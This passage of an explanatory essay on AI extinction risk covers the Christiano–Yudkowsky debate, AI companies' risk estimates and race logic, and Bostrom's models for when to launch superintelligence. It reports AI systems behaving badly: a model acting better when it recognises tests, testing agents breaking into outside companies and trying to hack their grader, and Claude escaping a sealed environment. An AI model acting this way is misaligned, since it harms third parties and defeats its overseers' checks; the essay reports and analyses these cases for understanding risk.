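He prefers to compare training with animal breeding. If people bred humans for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction, he thinks the humans they bred would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, it might not break down until far beyond that range. This comparison supports careful, gradual development, but the friendliness still might not survive in a superintelligence.

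Gradual progress could also make people careless. Christiano thought companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure wouldn't force them to solve it. His objection makes the scientific problem look easier, but the institutional problem is still very hard. He thought Yudkowsky had good arguments for worry but was far too confident, given how little work anyone had done on the problem.

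Some of the book's critics reject the comparison with space probes too. Engineers can often swap neighbouring layers of a neural network with little loss of performance, while swapping two parts of a rocket would destroy it. Larger networks also tend to be more robust. However, this robustness protects a system's abilities, which makes matters worse if the system has a bad aim.

### What each side sees in present models

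The chatbots of 2025 and 2026 are mostly polite and helpful, and optimists take this as evidence that present methods work. Yudkowsky and Soares point to exceptions, such as systems that seem to try to keep psychotic people psychotic, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". *IABIED Book Review* quotes critics who reply that these failures look human. They argue that because Hitler was a real person, a chatbot that imitates him has picked up something from human writing and shows no sign of alien drives.

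These critics also complain that the book's theory is untestable and compare its methods to theology. Yudkowsky had said in the Bankless session that his claim about very capable AI is falsifiable, but that if a test confirmed it, everyone would be dead. That answer is consistent, but it doesn't help people who have to estimate the odds beforehand.

Good behaviour from today's systems is weak evidence for either theory, because both predict it. Suppose someone starts out 90% sure that present methods lead to disaster. If that view gives an 80% chance of mostly well-behaved chatbots by now, and the optimistic view gives 95%, seeing them should lower his confidence only to about 88%. To change his mind much further, he would need to see something that one theory predicts and the other doesn't.

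Attempts to train away deception come closer to providing one. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained the o3 model to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests, including many unlike the training. Christiano's side would hope for this kind of result, since researchers found a dangerous habit early and nearly eliminated it.

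But the model also became more likely to recognise that it was being tested, and it behaved better when it did. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model thinks nobody is checking. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI with bad aims could learn to look more aligned than it is. The experiment shows why a low failure rate in tests doesn't establish a low rate elsewhere, though it doesn't show that o3 had such aims. The break-ins that AI agents carried out in 2026 don't settle the dispute either, because the two sides can interpret them differently, as early failures that people survived and can learn from or as signs of what stronger systems will do.

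Automated alignment research matters more for the odds, because it could change how much people know by the time of the first critical attempt. Christiano predicted in 2022 that AI would become useful for this work well before it became catastrophically dangerous. He argued that in most fields checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it, so people could use ideas they would never have had themselves. Yudkowsky replies that people can't reliably check the work of a system that is smarter than they are and may want to fool them.

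Some early evidence supports Christiano. In 2025 Anthropic had AI agents look for a hidden flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Single agents found it in at most 13% of attempts, and a method that combined many investigations found it in 42%. However, the researchers already knew the answer and could easily tell when an agent was right, whereas Yudkowsky's objection applies to problems where nobody knows the answer.

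AI also has to speed up alignment research more than it speeds up the work that makes AI more powerful. If it doubles the speed of both, researchers will have learned no more about alignment by the time dangerous systems arrive than they would have without its help. Christiano expected both to speed up, and he didn't claim that this would solve the problem.

Even so, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that when he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. He and Yudkowsky now agree that present methods are not good enough. They disagree about whether people can find better ones before someone builds a superintelligence, and the behaviour of today's chatbots is only indirect evidence about that.

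## AI developers who state high risks and build anyway

Few people who run AI companies are as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, but several put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 25% and keep building. Their defence resembles Yudkowsky's in 1999, when he accepted a dangerous AI because he expected something worse without it. The worse outcome they fear is a superintelligence built by somebody less careful.

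### The odds they give

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave his best-known estimate at a summit in Washington on 17 September 2025. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* also quotes him giving a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". In June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had reported his range as 10–25%.

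| Who | Estimate | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | AI going "really, really badly" | On stage, September 2025 |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Up to 20% | AI destroying the world | Axios, June 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly at Google | 10–20% | Human extinction | Axios, September 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years | His own post, September 2026 |

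Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. His figure is lower than Amodei's but in some ways more alarming, because it covers only extinction within the next decade. TechRadar interpreted Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" as including misuse and damage to society.

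Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that the companies were "sailing in unknown waters". The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes a post of 14 September 2026 in which he said AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if one person or company gained too much power. He put no number on the risk either time. Yann LeCun, who also runs an AI company, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities, presumably including himself, is making a wild guess.

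Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, considered the underlying risk of an AI catastrophe "pretty high" but was optimistic because he expected people to work harder to prevent one as it became more likely. His reasoning holds only if people can see the danger in time to act.

Amodei's 25% estimate is for a world in which Anthropic exists and competes with other companies. Judging whether Anthropic should exist also requires an estimate for a world without it.

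### The argument for joining

*Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) explains why a company worried about AI would build it. Anthropic's founders expected rapid progress to continue, and although they might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, they thought they should prepare for the future they expected. They also thought safety researchers needed access to the most capable models, because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. If future models were going to be very dangerous, experiments on large models might be the only way to get convincing evidence of that.

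Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet" in a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. The company says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

OpenAI's founders had reasoned similarly. When they announced the organisation in 2015, they wanted a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affected society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

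Suppose other companies will build a superintelligence anyway, with a 70% chance of a good outcome. If a careful company can raise that to 75% by joining them, it should join, even though it will be helping to build something with a 25% chance of ending badly.

The five points could come from the chance that the careful company finishes first. If that chance is one in four, and its AI would have a 90% chance of going well, the overall chance is

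0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.75

The benefit depends on both a company's chance of finishing first and how much safer it is than its rivals. A careful company that is far behind adds little, and so does a leading company that is only slightly safer.

But joining may also speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety work. If that lowers the chance of a good outcome by ten points, to 65%, the company should have stayed out.

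### Whether each company creates the race it cites

Critics think the developers have underestimated this downside. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 document, Matuschak complains that the document doesn't discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other companies, or the strong incentives to go faster that the company's founders, funders and employees would face.

Anthropic acknowledged that safety research could accelerate dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but didn't release it publicly until the gap between Claude and the best available models had narrowed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier. Anthropic later released models, beginning with Claude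 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier.

The industry's history partly supports the critics. OpenAI began as an attempt to develop AI responsibly. Some of its researchers led the work on GPT-3, an important early language model, and then left to found Anthropic as a more careful company. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems, and launched xAI within months. Each new company could argue that the others would go ahead without it, and its entry strengthened that argument for the next company.

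The claim that others will build AI anyway can be true when any one company considers quitting but false if all the companies act together. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 75% if every company stays in the race, 70% if one careful company leaves, and 85% if they all slow down together. Each careful company is then right not to leave on its own, but the claim gives it no reason to oppose an agreement to slow down.

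Amodei (November 2026) answered in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can make its competitors more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy because the company has sometimes given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

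In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and elsewhere, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic has this influence on its rivals. But he thinks its racing also makes others race towards superintelligence, and that even its own safety standards are badly inadequate. If so, getting rivals to adopt those standards would not be worth the time lost.

A company at the frontier might also help bring about an agreement. In the example where joining lowers the odds from 70% to 65%, suppose an agreement would raise them to 85% and could not happen without the company. Joining would then leave the odds at 70% if it gave the agreement a 25% chance (0.25 × 85 + 0.75 × 65 = 70). That is a lot to expect of one company, though in 2026 Amodei did get his rivals to discuss the idea.

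### AI systems that help build AI

In a January 2026 essay quoted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei wrote that AI systems might be only one or two years from building their successors on their own. By June, according to his *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI systems were writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures.

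OpenAI published a different measure in November. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives OpenAI's scores as 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023. By the end of 2025 the total fall since 2022 was still less than 0.10. In 2026 the score dropped to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model, a bigger improvement in under a year than in the previous three or so. (Perplexity in the textbook sense can't be below 1, so OpenAI must be using some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one.)

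These scores suggest a sharp acceleration, but they miss much of the models' progress. They imply that models improved by less than 0.02 between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, a period in which AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity leaves out gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the figures because OpenAI calculates them on its internal code.

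In late 2026, AI was speeding up AI research, but people were still directing it. Amodei wrote in November that no AI could yet build its successor without human involvement and have that successor do the same, but that one might be able to soon.

If AI progress speeds up further progress, a small lead is worth more, so it matters more that a careful company has it. This strengthens the case for such a company to join the race. But racing also becomes more dangerous because developers have less time to find and correct mistakes, which weakens the case for joining.

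### The break-ins and the pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes agents attacking targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

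Anthropic had its own incidents. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that during one cybersecurity test, Claude escaped a supposedly sealed environment and got into the systems of three real companies. Amodei said incidents at other companies, including his own, were similar but less severe. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that in August Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of its models going off the rails from "very low" to "low".

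The incidents weaken the case for joining, which assumes that some developers are much safer than others. If the careful company's AI in the earlier example had a 75% chance of going well instead of 90%, its one-in-four chance of finishing first would add only 1.25 percentage points to the overall odds of a good outcome, and a small acceleration of the race would cancel that gain. A few incidents can't show how much safer some developers are, but they show that a company can take safety seriously and still lose control of its models during a test.

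Competition can also weaken a careful company's promises. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. In February 2026, Semafor reported, the company dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This follows from the argument for joining, since a pause helps a less careful rival that is close behind. But it also makes the careful company's behaviour depend partly on its least careful rival.

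*OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the development and release of new models in August because of security and alignment concerns, and suspended some training for about two weeks. In September it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, OpenAI later said that this second pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it often made major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards.

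### What an extra year or two would buy

In July an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had urged the industry to prepare for a possible slowdown. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the Hugging Face break-in left many people much more alarmed. Amodei joined the call on 12 September. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He believed "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment.

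He had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and he still thought a pause then would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. In his view, using them to study the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a year of delay in 2026 was worth much more than a year in 2023. But a pause in 2023 could still have helped governments prepare, even if alignment researchers had gained little from it.

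His estimate of what a year or two could achieve is optimistic. If research lowered the risk by 10% a year, the illustrative rate in Binder's model, a 25% risk would still be about 20% after two years. To halve it in that time, researchers would have to lower it by about 29% a year. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks many years of slower progress are necessary to make the risk very small.

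Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all supported Amodei's call, and Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. The Race to the Top was working as Amodei had described. But by December, Mowshowitz reported that the companies were giving evaluators less access than employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Chinese suspicion is easy to understand, because Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and make sure it did not overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

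On 30 November both companies went further. Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block dangerous models and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day wait. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his announcement that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

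Lifland estimated how much time these measures would gain, using a model of AI progress with very uncertain results. The medians are below.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, required by law | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

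He estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Research continues while the training run waits, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

Even the legal requirement would therefore gain less than six months, while Amodei considered a year the minimum. If a 25% risk halves over two years, an extra five months would lower it to about 22%.

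On the same day, OpenAI proposed limiting how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. *People must remain in control of the future* describes this limit as necessary to keep people in charge, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. But as Diario TI points out, OpenAI didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

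Amodei still rejected a pause because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expected great benefits from AI, and believed it could be built safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume slowly, and only if the negotiations failed. He argues that the American lead is far too short to allow the years of extra work he thinks are necessary.

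Only the first of Amodei's reasons depends on what others do. Mowshowitz asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. If he would not, the other two reasons have to justify building superintelligence by themselves. Mowshowitz found no argument in the essay for the belief that Anthropic can build it safely. Two months earlier, Anthropic's head of alignment science had said that the company had no plan for controlling a superintelligence.

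## Bostrom's 2026 comparison of building with never building

AI developers who accept high risks also expect large benefits if things go well. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom tries to work out how much risk those benefits could justify. In his simplest model, launching a superintelligence immediately gives people now alive a longer life expectancy than never launching one, unless the superintelligence is more than 97% likely to kill them all. The arithmetic is correct, but there is dispute over whether life expectancy is the right measure and whether other ways of lengthening life deserve more attention.

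### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. Without an operation, a patient with severe heart disease might live for several more months, with a small risk of dying each day. He could die during the operation, but if it works he gains many years of better health. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead, in which a healthy player risks death for very little.

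Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day. He expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody does.

Bostrom deliberately takes a person-affecting view, though he doesn't claim it is the right view overall. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work that he says may never get done.

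This choice makes waiting look much worse. If Ord's figures are right, humanity has about a 97% chance of surviving the next forty years without superintelligence, but the average person alive today will probably be dead by then.

### Launching now or never

Suppose the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

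(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1%. At a risk of exactly 97%, people have a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years on average. That is worth 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have.

The 40 years is roughly life expectancy at birth worldwide, about 73, minus the age of the typical person alive today, a little over 30. The 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If people kept that death rate forever, they would live on average about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years.

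Bostrom also gives a general version, in which launching is better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ is the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises from 97.1% to 98.6%.

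The highest acceptable risk is much lower if the gain is modest. If superintelligence raises life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The threshold also falls if few people benefit. If only one person in a hundred had a life expectancy of 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the threshold would be about 25%.

The risk in these formulas is the risk of death, so surviving counts as success. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. But people might not want to live under an AI that ignored their wishes, and some readers objected that the model leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude. If those are likely, life expectancy is a poor measure of what people stand to gain.

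### How long to wait

Few people would choose between launching today and never launching if they could also launch later, when the risk was lower. In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year while people continue to die at the usual rate. Life expectancy for a launch after *t* years is

(1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)) ÷ *m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*) ÷ *m*₁

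The first part is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. *P* is the risk that remains at launch.

If the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, an immediate launch gives a life expectancy of 700 years. Life expectancy peaks at about 910 years with a delay of 9.4 years. The table gives the best delay for other cases.

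| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

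(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, apparently a misprint, since Bostrom's own formula gives 31.4.)

Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk both favour an early launch, while rates in between favour the longest waits. In the column for a 50% risk, if the risk falls by 1% a year, waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 50.5%, but 2.5% of people die before they can benefit, so waiting does more harm than good. If the risk falls by 90% a year, waiting is very worthwhile at first, but within two years the risk is so low that waiting longer gains little.

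The highest risk worth accepting at launch is

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. (For a fall of 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105, because the model treats the fall as continuous.) This is nearly the same as Binder's formula, with a person's risk of death in place of the danger to humanity. The 2.5% a year that would justify haste in Binder's example is far above Ord's estimate of the danger to humanity, but Bostrom gets the same rate from ordinary deaths. The person-affecting view therefore provides the urgency that nanotechnology provided for Yudkowsky in 1999.

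But 2.5% is too high for the next few decades. It would be correct if everyone had the same risk of death at every age, but most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die much later. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The rate will rise as today's population ages, so 1% is a more realistic average for the next two decades.

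With a 1% death rate, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 17 years instead of nine. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is nearly nine years instead of eight months. The comparison between launching now and never launching doesn't change, because it depends only on how long people live on average.

Even on Bostrom's assumptions, a pessimist about AI should prefer a long halt if it could hold. Suppose AI built now has a 10% chance of going well, and AI built by enhanced people in 25 years has a 60% chance. Launching now gives a life expectancy of 140 years, while waiting gives about 470, even though nearly half of the people alive today would die during the halt. Someone who gives AI built now a 50% chance should launch now, since launching would then give 700 years, more than the 470 from waiting.

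### Discounting, quality of life and age

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a decade from now counts for about three-quarters as much as one today. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 1.8 times as much as one of 40 years, compared with 35 times as much without discounting. The threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to about 44%.

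Bostrom then assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which has the opposite effect. Finally, he allows that people may value an extra decade less if they already have centuries ahead of them. For example, few people would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails. The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, for an initial risk of 50%.

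| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | At once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | At once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| And extra years worth gradually less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The additions matter most when safety research is slow, where the best choice varies between launching at once and waiting for a generation. They hardly change the best delay when research is faster.

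A better future can justify only a limited amount of risk. With a 3% discount rate and AI risk falling by 10% a year, waiting is best whenever the risk is above about 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. A person can enjoy that future only if the launch succeeds, so some delay is worthwhile to improve the odds of success.

The best length of time to wait depends on a person's age. If a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula for years of life gives a best wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and nearly thirteen years for someone with sixty. The person with ten years left would probably die during the longer wait.

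Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse-off favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less time to wait and people with miserable lives have less to lose. He also considers the opposite view, that someone who has lived to about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer. That view would give priority to the young, who would want a later launch. He thinks people hold this view mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure.

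He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but it doesn't show that they would gamble it, along with their grandchildren's lives, on a superintelligence.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, safety research advances at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once people have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, because they can then study and test the system itself and use it to help with the research. Progress would slow again once researchers had made the easiest improvements.

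In one of his scenarios, people take five years to build such a system, and the risk falls by 5% a year during that time. Once the system is ready, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year. It then falls by 5% a year again, and later by 2%. If the risk starts at 50%, it is about 39% when the system is ready and 20% after a pause of 1.3 years. That is the best time to launch, because the risk then falls too slowly to justify waiting longer.

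If people could also build the system sooner, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip the first five years and keep the pause. The risk at launch would be 26% instead of 20%, but everyone would get the benefits five years earlier. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should build the system quickly, then slow down before putting it to full use.

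The advice depends on the burst of progress at the end. Such a burst is plausible if, as Christiano thinks, researchers can learn from dangerous systems while they can still contain them. But if Yudkowsky is right that a system may deceive its makers once it is capable enough to matter, testing it could give them false confidence at the most dangerous moment. In that case, the five years of work beforehand would be worth more than it is in the model.

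Bostrom models tests that each give only a little information about a system's risk. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes a test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time. If you thought you were equally likely to have either system, a single pass would raise your confidence that you had the safer one only from 50% to 53%. Repeated tests still help, because people can launch sooner after a run of passes and keep working after failures. In the scenario above, with the starting risk now unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. This assumes that the results are genuine and that decision-makers act on them.

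Somebody also has to be able to stop. The simplest pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. It needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But Bostrom thinks the leader's advantage is only a few months, much less than the 1.3 years in his scenario. Longer pauses need governments, and he lists many ways for those to go wrong:

- A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later.
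- Development may move to less careful countries, secret projects or the military.
- Hardware and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- Enforcement may require a powerful apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.
- A temporary pause may become permanent.

The last danger can arise even if everyone acts sensibly. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, they may always prefer, for their own benefit, to postpone the launch another few decades, and their successors will have the same reason to wait when the date arrives. A person-affecting view could therefore lead to endless delay.

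These are good reasons to design a pause carefully. But Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, so we can't tell whether they outweigh the benefits of a pause that works. He also accepts that even a failed campaign for a pause might do some good, for example by attracting money to safety research.

### Longer life or greater wealth

Another model shows how much of Bostrom's case depends on longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied how long a society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly risk of causing extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

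Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year. People currently value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. They should keep using the AI until that ratio reaches ten, when a 10% rise in consumption is worth as much to them as 1% of their remaining life. How soon this happens depends on how much an extra pound is worth to a rich person.

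| Value of an extra pound to someone twice as rich | Best time to stop | Consumption by then | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| An eighth as much | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

On the first assumption, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth. On the second, it stops within five years, and even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off risk of only about 14%, because money can improve a person's life only so much.

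Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk rises greatly when Jones lets AI reduce mortality too. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy, which by the rule for launching now or never would justify a risk of up to 50% even with no increase in wealth. Extra wealth has diminishing value, as a second car adds less to a person's life than the first did, but a year of good health at 90 may be worth as much as one at 40.

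Bostrom allows the value of extra life to fall, but much more slowly. Someone with twice as much life ahead values an extra year about 84% as much. He takes this from health economics research on how people value different lengths of life. That research can't establish whether the pattern holds over centuries, because nobody has lived that long. If the value of extra life fell as quickly as the value of extra money does in the last two rows of the table, the case for accepting a high risk would be much weaker.

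### Life extension by other means

Longer life is the main benefit of superintelligence, but ordinary medicine might also extend life by slowing ageing, perhaps with the help of weaker AI systems. If medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, launching now would still be better than never launching in Bostrom's model, as long as the risk of catastrophe was below 94%. But if the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, the best delay before launching would rise from 9.4 years to about 15.

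Bostrom considers a more dramatic case, in which people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. They could then wait fifty years for safer AI with about the same risk of dying as they now face over ten years. The prospect would justify a longer wait even before the treatments arrived.

Critics replied that he never estimates how likely this is. They said he models safety progress in great detail but gives only a few tables to the development that could change his answer most, showing what would follow if it happened. The objection is fair, because a few good treatments for ageing would help people now alive whether or not anyone built a superintelligence, and would make it safer to wait. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would favour a later launch, but pointed out that it had been slow so far and that expensive treatments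 might not reach most of the world.

Others suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it works, people who die while superintelligence is delayed might still benefit from it later. Bostrom thought there was a decent chance that existing methods preserve enough of the brain, but hardly anyone uses them. Wider use would weaken the case for haste, but only to the extent that people could count on being revived.

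### The many, the few and the future

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk in his model could also be the share of the population that dies. One reader objected that a 97% chance that everyone dies would then have the same score as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but the first is arguably worse because the second leaves survivors who can have children and rebuild.

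Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that building AI raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%, and isn't meant to show that a risk that high is acceptable. He added the later models because the simple one leaves out so much. He also saw a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and letting technological progress continue.

The first answer addresses the 97% figure but not the whole objection, since the best launch in the later models often still carries a risk of around 20%. The second is less convincing, because developers who launch an AI knowing it has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone are doing more than letting progress continue.

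Neglecting future generations matters more, because even a small concern for them can change the result. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model for years of life is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%.

| Length of wait | Life expectancy of people now alive | Risk of extinction at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 774 years | 32% |
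| 22 years | about 695 years | 16% |
| 50 years | about 415 years | 4% |

People who would give up just a tenth of their life expectancy for humanity's sake should wait 22 years, which halves the risk of extinction. Someone who cares mostly about humanity's future would wait at least fifty. On Ord's figures, other dangers would add a few percentage points to the risk over that time, far fewer than the wait would remove.

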